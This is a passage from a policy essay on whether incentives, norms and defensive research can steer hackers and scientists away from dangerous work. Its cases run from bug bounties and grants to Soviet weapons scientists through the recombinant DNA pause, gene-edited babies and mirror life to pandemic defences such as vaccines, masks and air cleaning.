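National attack figures don't help much either. In December 2016 police in 13 countries arrested 34 people over booters and interviewed and cautioned another 101. Collier and colleagues found no separate fall in attacks afterwards. But the closure of the HackForums market was already holding attacks down, so a small effect would have been hard to see.

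Research on other young offenders offers some hope. In 2018, David Wilson and colleagues reviewed 19 evaluations of police schemes that kept young people out of court and often gave them some kind of help. They estimated that if 50 per cent of those who went through the courts reoffended, about 44 per cent of those diverted would. Most of these young people had committed ordinary minor offences. Young hackers may respond differently because, unlike most shoplifters, they have a skill that employers will pay for.

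### Paying people to find flaws

A bug bounty, a reward that a company pays for finding bugs, is a better outlet than Developer Mode for people who want a puzzle, because the task is to break in. It also removes most of the legal risk for people who follow the rules and gives them public credit.

Microsoft launched a bug bounty for Xbox in January 2020, offering up to $20,000 for flaws in the Xbox network and services. It therefore offered less to someone who wanted to take a console apart, which is the kind of work Gaasedelen did six years later.

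Bounties do find flaws. Matthew Finifter and colleagues calculated in 2013 that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and that outsiders had found roughly a quarter of the flaws it fixed in released versions. The repairs are useful even if none of those outsiders would have attacked anyone, so a company can find a bounty worthwhile without believing the outlet hypothesis.

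A 2018 survey by HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, doesn't show whether bounties also reduce the number of attackers. Hackers ranked money fourth among their reasons for hacking, behind learning, challenge and fun, which are the motives an outlet is supposed to satisfy. But the respondents had already chosen legal work, and HackerOne didn't ask them what they would have done without it.

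Hotz did move to another outlet. In March 2014, three years after Sony sued him, Google paid him $150,000 for breaking into one of its laptops at a contest, and it hired him that summer. Other hackers dislike being paid. In a comment under bunniestudios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, someone signing as Felix, apparently the Xbox 360 hacker Felix Domke, wrote that hacking stops being fun once money is involved.

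People who do hack for money can compare prices. In 2019 Apple's highest standard reward for reporting a flaw was $1 million, while Zerodium, a broker that sold flaws to governments, was offering up to $2 million for a way into an iPhone.

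## Can scientists be steered away from dangerous research?

Steering is aimed at researchers, whereas bug bounties and police workshops try to redirect people who might break into computer systems. Governments usually steer researchers by paying for safer work. Scientists sometimes steer themselves by agreeing not to pursue a line of research. Governments have mostly paid after people knew how to make a weapon, but scientists can reach an agreement before anyone knows how.

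### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost their jobs or much of their pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Western governments feared that some of these scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

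The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Teams of scientists competed for grants by proposing civilian projects, such as an oral measles vaccine or an airborne laser for finding leaks in pipelines. Every team had to include some weapons researchers, who could stay at their own institutes and earn extra money for peaceful work. By the end of 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, according to Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. The funding totalled $785 million, or about $11,000 per participant over thirteen years, and some of that went on equipment. In *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*, Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, puts the number of former weapons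 scientists who eventually took part at more than 30,000.

The United States also ran its own programmes, which were meant to give weapons experts permanent civilian jobs. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* describes how some of them shifted towards short research contracts, which were easier to arrange and count. Officials could tell Congress that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of scientists, but the number of new jobs never exceeded a few thousand. Some of those jobs were also a poor substitute for weapons design. The Pentagon chose American partners by lowest bid, and many of them made low-tech consumer goods, an arrangement one scientist likened to asking the nuclear designers at Los Alamos to make nappies.

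Schweitzer had expected the ISTC to last ten years. It was still in Moscow in 2010, when Russia announced its withdrawal. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* gives several reasons: Russia was spending more on science again, most of the Soviet generation had died or retired, and the security agencies worried about espionage. The ISTC is now based in Astana, Kazakhstan.

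### What a grant changed

The best evidence that ISTC grants affected anyone's intentions comes from a survey reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). The US State Department paid for the survey to find out whether the grants worked. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at about twenty institutes and university departments.

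Gerber and Ball explain that the pollsters drew names at random from three groups: scientists who had received ISTC money, those who had applied without success, and those who had never applied. The pollsters interviewed disproportionately many people from the first two groups, so Gerber and Ball weighted the answers to correct for this. Each person received $10, and only 52 of those contacted refused to take part. The pollsters asked the scientists about their income and grants, their views on the changes in Russian science, and whether scientists are responsible for how others use their work. They also asked whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.

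Twenty-one per cent said they would. Among scientists with a Western grant, 12 per cent said so, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. About half of the sample had a Western grant, so the gap is too large to be due to chance in who was interviewed. Older scientists, women and people who lived around Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had worked on weapons were as willing as their colleagues, which is a little worrying, since the programmes existed mainly for them.

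Something other than the grant may have made the difference. Western funders chose the winners, who may already have had better English or friends in foreign laboratories, and so better places to go than North Korea. The survey allows a partial check. In a conference paper with the same title as the lecture, Ball and Gerber reported that Russian grants did not make scientists any less willing to go. Russian foundations also award grants through peer review, so if being good enough to win a grant explained the result, the winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. But Russian grants were fairly small and didn't bring foreign colleagues, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Western money from the effect of already having Western contacts.

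Respondents may also have answered less than candidly. The interviewers told all of them that the survey was meant to evaluate Western programmes, which gave grant holders a good reason not to mention an interest in Iran.

The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most. Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the pollsters into its institutes. The summary of the 2005 article calls those interviewed "Russian WMD scientists", but they worked at open institutes that did civilian as well as military research. The pollsters also had to replace 130 people on their lists who were working abroad or in distant places, so anyone who had already gone to Iran would have been missed. In 2004 Ball and Gerber got interviews with 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees ask the questions, and a scientist thinking of working for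 Syria would be unlikely to tell a colleague. They left those answers out of their 2008 analysis.

### Who received the money

Grants can't keep weapons scientists at home if the money goes to other people. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit done for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, examined who had received money from Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, an Energy Department programme with much the same purpose as the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The ISTC handled some of the programme's payments, but the audit did not cover the ISTC's own grants.

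The auditors found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants, of whom 3,472 (54 per cent) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These people received an average of about $2,900, compared with about $5,000 for those who did claim experience, so 40 per cent of the money went to people outside the programme's main target. The auditors also found 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who would have been at most 21 when the Soviet Union ended. One project proposed 27 people for the department to approve but paid 152.

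These figures rest on what participants said about themselves. Sharon Weiner of American University explains in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that institute managers knew projects with more weapons experts were more likely to be approved, so some participants probably exaggerated their expertise. Others may have kept quiet about theirs, since Russia treated its scientists' backgrounds as a state matter and refused to supply their CVs. The 97 projects were not a random sample either. Still, Weiner also concluded that at least half of the American programmes' resources went to people without relevant skills.

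The department said its programme had created 2,790 long-term jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to report them honestly. At one institute credited with 350 jobs, officials told the auditors that only 160 people had worked on the projects, most of them part-time.

The Russian weapons scientists most likely to be tempted into dangerous work were older specialists who had lost their status and had few skills that a private company would pay for. Younger scientists could often find work in the new economy, or expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex, according to the Arms Control Association. Some American laboratory officials defended paying younger scientists because older colleagues could pass on weapons skills to them. That is a fair point about tacit knowledge, but it doesn't make the young the most urgent case.

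The programmes also missed people who had left their institutes. In 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had helped Iran, and other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute until 1989. Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says that his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The Diplomat points out that the American programmes would have turned him away because he no longer worked at the institute.

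### Whether anyone sold what they knew

Neither the survey nor the audit can show how much weapons knowledge left Russia, or how much the grants kept there. Ball and Gerber counted people who would consider going, and the auditors counted people who received money. Someone who had sold a design would have had strong reason to hide it from the researchers and the auditors.

The mass departure that Western governments feared did not happen. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (National Academies, 2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then. But Iran and Syria apparently found a few Russian specialists in chemical and biological weapons during the 1990s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons work, had emigrated to the United States,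 Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

The grants may be only part of the reason scientists stayed at home. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, argues that demand for Russian experts was lower than Western governments assumed. Countries that build nuclear weapons almost always use their own scientists, after sending some of them abroad to learn. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already called this "brain drain through training", and mentioned a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg that the Russian government closed in 1998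 for national security reasons. Grants that keep Russian experts in Russia don't stop them from teaching foreign students there.

It may also take very few people to do serious damage. A 1996 National Academies assessment warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could be enough. Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 scientists are willing to sell their knowledge, and that each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 71 per cent. If grants reduce the number of willing scientists to 120, roughly the difference in Ball and Gerber's survey, the chance is still about 45 per cent. Grants would do more to hinder a country that has to recruit a whole team, because many scientists would have to agree.

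### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have sometimes agreed to stop risky research before there was a body of trained weapons experts. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. Much of the work used a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or adding DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. They had no legal power to enforce the request, but scientists generally complied.

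In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), they agreed that most of the research should continue under strict guidelines, which influenced the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later adopted. Harmless combinations of DNA needed little more than an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH issued its rules in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them.

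The pause held partly because scientists had to give up so little. It lasted about two years, as *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) recounts, and then scientists got nearly everything they wanted in a safer form. The weakened bacteria let them study the same genes. It also helped that most of the people able to do the work knew one another and depended on a few public funders.

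However, nobody can say how much harm the pause prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. The agreement also did not restrain the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

### The first edited babies

The norm against editing human embryos that will become babies was harder to enforce. A change made in an embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants, and in the early 2010s scientists could not rule out damage to other genes. But CRISPR, an editing method introduced in 2012, made the work cheap. By 2019, a template that cost $1,000 to design with older methods cost $65 with CRISPR. Laboratories all over the world had the tools, and there were already embryos in fertility clinics.

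At a 2015 conference, leading scientists called for slowing research toward gene-edited babies. Some countries banned it by law, and others, including China, had guidelines against it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. Several American scientists had known about his plans and some had advised him to stop, but none had warned the public. After an international outcry, a Chinese court convicted him and two colleagues and sentenced him to three years in prison.

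If He Jiankui only wanted to help the parents, he had an alternative to editing their embryos. The fathers had HIV, but clinics can wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus. This gives a couple a healthy baby, but it doesn't give a scientist the distinction of being first. Outlets for console hackers can also fail if they don't offer that distinction.

Other scientists condemned He quickly, partly because they expected to suffer for what he had done. One accused him of "jeopardizing the entire field of genetic engineering." O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested whether a scandal abroad can reduce support for gene editing at home. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,075 Americans, some of whom read an invented news story about edited babies in the United States, Britain or China. Reading about an American case reduced support for public funding and for patients' access to gene editing by about half a point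 on a scale from 0 to 10. Foreign cases had statistically similar effects. The effect was small, and the survey measured only what people said immediately after reading, but it suggests that scientists in one country have a selfish reason to care what their colleagues do in another.

The norm did not become a worldwide rule afterwards. In 2019 a group of scientists called for a five-year ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm, but some leading researchers disagreed. The World Health Organization published recommendations in 2021, but they are not binding on any country.

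A single violation of the norm against creating gene-edited babies puts a few children at risk. That is serious, but other people cannot catch an edited gene. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for research on an organism that could spread by itself.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life would be that kind of organism. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of both, as RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, most medicines might not work on it, and predators might be unable to eat it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

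In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They believed that nobody was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria. This is unusually good evidence that scientists can be steered away from dangerous research, because some of those who issued the warning had given up an ambition of their own.

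Scientists who gave up trying to make mirror bacteria could also keep much of what had attracted them to the field. Enzymes in the body have trouble breaking down mirror-image molecules, so drugs made from them might last longer. Chemists can already build small mirror molecules for such drugs without a living cell, though mirror bacteria might one day make large quantities more cheaply.

Scientists disagree about how far towards a living mirror cell research should go. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass saying that almost everyone agrees about mirror life itself, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would be very useful for producing mirror drugs, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. *A New Social Compact to Grapple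 with Mirror Life* (2025), a meeting report, says that some people see mirror ribosomes and organisms as an attractive platform for medicine, while others see them as a line nobody should cross.

*Mirror Life* (2025) points to an article in *Nature* that year by the chemist Ting Zhu, who asked whether even research on mirror-image molecules should stop. His laboratory had made the RNA for a mirror ribosome by 2022, but not its roughly fifty proteins. So the researchers who would lose most from an early limit are among the few who could take the next step. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on where the research might lead.

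Mirror life didn't exist as of November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to make it in ten to thirty years. In March, according to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on rules, but there was no accepted way to turn scientists' agreement into a rule for everyone. RAND's strategy recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China. It argues that secrecy would be impossible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that an agreement limited to allies might start the competition it was meant to prevent.

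The agreement has held for two years, but keeping it has been fairly easy, since nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. It will be harder to keep if a laboratory gets within a few steps of making one.

### Few people, an early start and a good substitute

The pause on recombinant DNA and the warning about mirror life both began when few people could do the work, and before companies had built products or scientists had spent whole careers on the dangerous version. Both also left a safer way to pursue most of the same aims. Embryo editing had a substitute too, and the norm against it was older than CRISPR, but by 2018 far more people had the means to break it. This suggests that a good substitute is not enough when one ambitious person can act alone. Three cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since two of them met all three conditions.

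AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* looks at other technologies and similarly finds that scientists have most influence over a technology early in its development, and that social norms work best alongside enforceable rules. One of its examples is solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Climate scientists long treated research on the subject as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small field can agree quickly because a few respected people set its habits, but one of them can also undo the agreement.

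AI Impacts is cautious about how much these cases prove. Society might have gained a great deal from geoengineering or more nuclear power stations, but it isn't clear that any one company or government could have kept most of the benefit. People may have held back partly because they stood to gain little themselves.

### When the work moves abroad

Critics of research restrictions argue that scientists will move to a country with looser rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt give several examples. American researchers took genetic work on embryos to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking US law. South Korea tightened its rules after a 2005 cloning scandal, and some Korean scientists later moved their laboratories to the United States, China or Qatar.

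To find out how often researchers move abroad to escape strict rules, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tracked more than 100,000 of them through the addresses on genetic engineering papers published from 2002 to 2021. They scored 39 countries by how strict their rules on gene editing were, then compared moves between countries before and after CRISPR appeared in 2012, because a sudden breakthrough should make such moves more tempting. They allowed for differences in wealth, research spending and the quality of universities.

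After 2012, countries with strict rules became less attractive to gene-editing researchers, but the effect was small. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany, one of these countries, lost about 31 gene-editing researchers this way between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. Researchers in an unrelated field showed no similar change, which makes it more likely that the rules were responsible. Countries with strict rules also had fewer clinical trials and patent applications in gene editing after 2012.

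In the models with full controls, strict countries seem to have attracted slightly more researchers than lenient ones before 2012, though that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The small later change roughly cancels out this difference, so the study is better evidence that strict countries lost an advantage than that scientists were fleeing them. It also gives each country one score for the whole period, although some countries changed their rules during it.

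Losing an average of four researchers a year matters little if the aim is to keep most gene editing responsible, but it matters more if the aim is to prevent a particular experiment everywhere, because one of the four might want to do it. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect scientists to move when a breakthrough promises large rewards, countries have different rules, and scientists are free to leave. Making a mirror bacterium currently promises few rewards and plenty of blame, so scientists have little reason to move abroad to do it. But a mirror ribosome might be worth a lot to a drug company, and a country that allowed it could attract the few people able to build one.

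## Does putting research into defence limit the damage when control fails?

Steering can also move researchers towards protective work, such as vaccines or better ways to clean the air. A vaccine still works after somebody breaks an agreement not to build something dangerous, when the agreement itself gives little protection. Differential technology development builds on this difference by slowing down risky technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 because he doubted that anyone could enforce a ban completely, and a single breach might be fatal if the technology was a machine that copied itself in the wild. He thought people had more power over which of two technologies came first.

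The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually invent everything they can. Anders Sandberg, in the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages and might then have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas. Bostrom added in 2019 that when protection can't come first, shortening the wait for it still helps.

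In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) distinguish between technologies that make another technology less risky and low-risk substitutes for it. Carbon capture reduces the harm from a coal-fired power station, while solar panels replace it. The paper also separates safety technologies, which modify the dangerous thing, from defensive ones, which leave it as it is. Software that makes a DNA synthesiser refuse dangerous orders is a safety technology, and a vaccine is a defensive one.

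The strategy works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

### The gap between hazard and defence

A simple model shows how control and protective research fit together. Let T be the time when a hazard becomes widely available, and D the time when a defence is in place. If D is later than T, people are exposed in between:

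exposed period = D − T

If the defence comes first, the exposed period is zero. Control moves T back, and redirected research brings D forward.

Suppose that many people will be able to make a certain dangerous virus in four years, but a defence against it will take ten years to develop. Suppose also that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack.

| Policy | T (years from now) | D (years from now) | Exposed years | Chance of an attack |
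|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 10 | 6 | 26% |
| Delay the hazard by three years | 7 | 10 | 3 | 14% |
| Speed up the defence by three years | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14% |
| Do both | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay the hazard, but start work on the defence three years late | 7 | 13 | 6 | 26% |

In the last case, people use the extra three years to put off defence research, so the six dangerous years start later but are no fewer. The model oversimplifies by treating T and D as single dates. A few experts could use the hazard before T, and a defence usually reaches some people years before others, so combining the delay with defence research would still leave a low risk.

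Delay can even increase the total risk if some danger is present during the wait. A 1 per cent monthly risk adds up to about 10 per cent over ten months, but a 0.6 per cent monthly risk adds up to about 17 per cent over thirty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of AI development. In the model, a controller keeps the danger below a ceiling by slowing the work while safety research catches up. If that research is only a quarter as productive as the model otherwise assumes, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, though the comparison depends on how the model defines the danger.

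Extra research on defence also helps less when the hazard improves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technology that helps a country build nuclear weapons and technology that detects such projects. If the weapons technology doubles in power every three years, the chance that a country succeeds within ten years is 17 per cent with moderate improvements in detection, and about zero with large, early ones. If it doubles every seven months, the chance is 39 per cent even with the large, early improvements. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that limiting a fast-moving hazard takes control as well as defence.

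Control can sometimes move T a long way. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since a house lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. The United States has pressed for limits on its sales to China since 2018. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he guessed that catching up might take well over a decade. That guess may have been too confident, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype, though it had not yet made a working chip.

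Where there is no such chokepoint, control causes less delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI, and finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity delays its catching up by only 1.3 months. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones.

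Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives one reason the delay is usually temporary. The first AI model with a dangerous skill may need an enormous computing centre, but a couple of years later a similar model can often run on a good gaming laptop. To keep the skill from spreading, a government would have to watch more and more people. Toner would delay the spread a little and use that time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. For biological attacks, she suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

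### What pandemic protection can do

Covid-19 tested how quickly a defence can arrive once a hazard has appeared. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that covid vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

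Much of that speed came from earlier work. Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the American government spent about $337 million before the pandemic on research that led to the mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus. It spent another $31.6 billion after the pandemic began, mostly on buying doses. The early research was about 1 per cent of the total, but those vaccines could not have been produced in 2020 without it, however much the government spent.

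Even at eleven months, the covid vaccines came too late for the people who died in 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that having a covid vaccine that quickly would have prevented about 8 million deaths. But most vaccines protect against a particular disease, so their makers can't finish one until they know what it must protect against. In the model, D for such a vaccine always comes after T.

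Masks and clean air have the advantage of working against diseases that nobody has identified yet, so they can be in place before an attack if someone buys the equipment early. In April 2020, American hospital buyers reported that the price of an N95 mask, which filters out at least 95 per cent of fine particles, had risen from 38 cents to $5.75.

Masks also protect people only if they wear them. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that free masks and repeated encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent, or 11 per cent in villages that received surgical masks. The benefit was modest, but most people in the villages given masks still weren't wearing them.

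Air cleaning requires less effort from people, since it works while they do other things. A home-made air cleaner made from a fan and four or five furnace filters costs about $75 and can clean the air in an ordinary classroom at least four times an hour. Ultraviolet lamps have done even better in the laboratory. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that hardly penetrates skin, by releasing bacteria into a room-sized chamber. It cut the number in the air by 98 per cent.

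Results in real buildings have been weaker. In a 2025 trial, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues put another kind of ultraviolet device in the shared areas of Australian care homes. In the main comparison, there was no clear reduction in respiratory infections, though a second analysis suggested a fall of about 12 per cent. Residents could still infect one another in places without the devices, so the trial doesn't show what lamps throughout a building would do.

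Early detection would give all these measures more time to work. In 2022, Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues proposed that American hospitals sequence all the genetic material in samples from some emergency patients to detect viruses nobody was looking for. They estimated that a network covering 30 per cent of the population would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. In their simulation, it had a 95 per cent chance of finding a covid-like virus by the time 79 people in the country had caught it.

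Several weak defences can stop an outbreak together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Cleaner air prevents 40 per cent of those infections, masks prevent 30 per cent of the rest, and prompt testing prevents a quarter of what remains:

3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.945

With all three measures in place, each case leads to slightly less than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks. Without the masks, each case would lead to 1.35 new cases and the outbreak would grow. If the virus were twice as contagious, each case would lead to 1.89 new cases even with all three in place, and people would need stronger measures.

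### When the attacker has the advantage

This arithmetic makes contagious disease easier to defend against than many other hazards, because a defence can succeed without protecting everyone. A defence against something that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, has to cover every possible target. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and protecting a city against it costs $10 million. The attacker pays for only one attack, but a country with 1,000 cities has to spend $10 billion, because the attacker can choose any city left unprotected.

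Defenders can afford to spend more than attackers, so defence can sometimes work even when it costs more than the attack. It fails when it costs more than a society can pay, or when attackers can change their methods faster than defenders can respond. Someone who released ten different viruses could force the world to make ten vaccines, though the same air filters would work against all ten viruses. For some attacks there may be no defence, however much is spent. Air filters and vaccines would do nothing against Bostrom's "easy nukes", and he accepts that differential technology development is no solution where destruction keeps its advantage even after both sides have the best possible technology. Mirror bacteria might be almost as hard to defend against, since even a drug that worked in people would not protect forests.

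*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because preventing every catastrophe would require defences that work against every weapon of mass destruction. But the paper concedes that defences might prevent some catastrophes, and a society that can stop a pandemic is safer even if it can't stop a bomb. The defences in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also include measures that keep essential services running during an attack, which can save lives when prevention has failed.

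### Telling protection from danger

Funders can speed up protective research only if they can recognise it, and Nielsen doubts that they reliably can. When Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s, many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker, who might vaccinate his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but he has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive.

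Judgements about which research is protective can change quickly. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call this protective work, though he has come to think that very powerful AI may turn out to be essential for protection. Officials can also overlook military uses. Sandberg describes how Soviet officials in the 1960s told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on how surfaces reflect radar had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

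Sandberg replies that some cases are much easier than others. It is easy to foresee the danger of an experiment designed to make a virus spread more easily. He also thinks people who disagree about whether a technology is good can often agree on what would make it safer. And mistakes matter less when the aim is to speed things up. If nineteen of twenty funders wrongly reject a useful air-cleaning project, the twentieth can still pay for it, whereas a dangerous experiment goes ahead if just one of twenty laboratories misjudges it.

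Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests mapping possible technologies to locate the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. However, a terrorist could also use the map.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) faced this problem with DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme it announced in 2021. Scientists would look for unknown viruses in animals and work out which ones could infect people, so that the world could prepare. Critics, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, argued that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would help an attacker more than a vaccine maker. USAID ended the programme in 2023. Research on masks and filters creates hardly any of this risk, which is another reason to start with them. It also doesn't require laboratories that hold dangerous organisms an insider could steal.

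### Who pays for protection

Companies are good at making products safe when their customers can see the danger. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which never really recovered after three crashes in its first year. Other manufacturers quickly learned to make safer aircraft. Refrigerator makers replaced poisonous ammonia with chemicals called CFCs, which were safer for refrigerator owners. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer. No individual customer bore that harm, and it took an international treaty to phase them out.

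Pandemic protection has the same problem. A restaurant that cleans its air protects its customers and everyone they meet afterwards, but only the restaurant pays. A drug that people may not need until later can also be hard to sell. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018, but doctors save new antibiotics for the worst infections, and the company filed for bankruptcy less than ten months later.

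Governments can fund defensive research instead, but their interest tends to fade after an emergency. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. It argued that the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, but many researchers disputed this.

Solar power is a more encouraging precedent. For decades it was too expensive to compete, but public support kept it going. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent. Early orders from hospitals and schools might also bring down the price of ultraviolet lamps, though nobody knows whether it would fall as fast. Private investors have shown some interest too. In 2024, the company Entrepreneur First launched a programme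 for start-ups working on defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation.

### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

That programme took its inspiration from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Buterin wants defences that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (Buterin 2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in a room's air, filters slow its spread, and ordinary hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends in two months even though only 60 per cent of people follow the advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The story is not a forecast, but it relies on the same arithmetic of combining several imperfect defences.

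Buterin distrusts central control partly because central authorities can cause the danger themselves. He notes that government-funded research may have started the covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. Safety rules tend to exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with very powerful AI. If attacking is easier than defending, frightened people may accept a protector who never gives up power.

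His argument is strongest for air cleaning, since a school can buy a filter without anyone's permission. It is weaker for vaccines, because the ones that arrived quickly in 2020 came from large companies with patents, and governments paid for billions of doses.

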